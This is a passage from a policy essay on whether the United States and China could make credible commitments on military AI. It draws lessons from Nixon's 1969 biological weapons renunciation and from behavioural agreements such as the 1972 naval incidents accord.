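Both governments also made clear that they meant to keep competing. Bessent said that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department had announced new limits on Chinese access to advanced chips. On the day of the meeting, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Nothing said in Shenzhen would have reassured a Chinese official who feared a decisive American advantage.

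### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did. This limited capability itself, and the United States destroyed its stockpile in the early 1970s. Writers on arms control often cite what happened next as a warning. Soviet officials reportedly didn't believe Nixon, and at the end of 1971 Moscow decided to expand its own programme.

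The evidence that Soviet leaders didn't believe him is mixed. It comes largely from former Soviet weapons scientists, who can reliably report what the KGB told them about the American programme but not what Soviet leaders thought. If Zilinskas is right that the heads of Soviet intelligence knew the American programme had ended, the signal reached the people best placed to judge it, and the Soviet Union went ahead with its own programme anyway. In that case, the story of a secret American programme may have served mainly to motivate the scientists.

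Washington also undermined its own signal with the false reports its double agent passed to Moscow. Whether or not these reports affected the Soviet decision, they gave Soviet analysts a good reason to doubt Nixon.

The United States gave up less than it appeared to when Nixon renounced biological weapons. American officials saw little military use for germs that took days to work and might drift back over their own troops, and the country kept its nuclear weapons. A hostile government with the same arsenal could have made the same promise and lost just as little. Outsiders also found it hard to check whether the United States was complying, because Nixon allowed defensive research to continue.

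The case is therefore better evidence that a rival may not match a concession with one of its own than that it will never believe one. A government that gave up a military AI programme would have even less proof to offer, since it could delete a model in front of inspectors and keep a copy.

### Promises that would cost more

A state could forgo a particular platform, such as large uncrewed submarines built to follow another country's missile submarines. Shipyards and test voyages are hard to hide, and a government planning a disarming strike would lose much more by giving up such vessels than one that only wanted to defend its coast. If 60 percent of peaceful governments but only 15 percent of hostile ones would accept the ban, a rival that saw a 20 percent chance of hostile intent should lower its estimate to about 6 percent when the state accepts. The loss would fall on the navy and its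 shipbuilders. A hostile state could still cheat by giving up a weapon it never wanted, so the rival should have a say in choosing the platform. Even a well-chosen ban would not restrict hacking.

Sharing military test results would be easier to arrange but also easier to fake. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for arms control on AI and point instead to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without limiting what states may have. An army that published honest results would show its enemies where its systems fail. A hostile army could publish only the flattering tests, or use impressive ones to intimidate. Letting foreign officers choose some of the test conditions would make faking harder, but a drone that waits for human approval in a test could be set not to wait in a war.

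China and the United States would both give up a lot by separating civilian AI companies from the armed forces. China would have to reverse military-civil fusion, and the United States would have to give up the classified agreements it signed with eight companies in May 2026. The armed forces would lose access to the best commercial models, the companies would lose contracts, and taxpayers would pay for a second set of engineers. A hostile state could avoid most of these losses by secretly keeping the link, as Moscow did with Biopreparat. A promise to separate the two would therefore be more believable from the United States, where employees, courts and journalists are more likely to expose a breach. This also makes the promise a bad deal for Washington, which would be more likely to be caught cheating.

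Vaynman and Volpe propose limiting behaviour instead of possession. States might agree not to send autonomous vessels within a set distance of each other's warships, or not to break into the computers that control nuclear forces. Each side's crews and network defenders can watch for breaches by the other without inspecting factories or reading code. A good precedent is the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union said their ships would stop simulating attacks on each other. They maintained it through the rest of the Cold War without limiting the size of either fleet.

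Limits on behaviour barely constrain a peaceful state and mainly restrict governments that like to harass their neighbours. They work less well when the victim can't tell who broke them. In 2015 the United States and China agreed not to steal trade secrets through hacking for commercial gain, and CNAS cites Beijing's poor record on that deal as a reason for vigilance. A patient aggressor could also obey every rule until it attacked. A rival could therefore conclude from years of good behaviour that the state wasn't looking for a fight yet, but would learn much less about what it would do once it had a decisive advantage.
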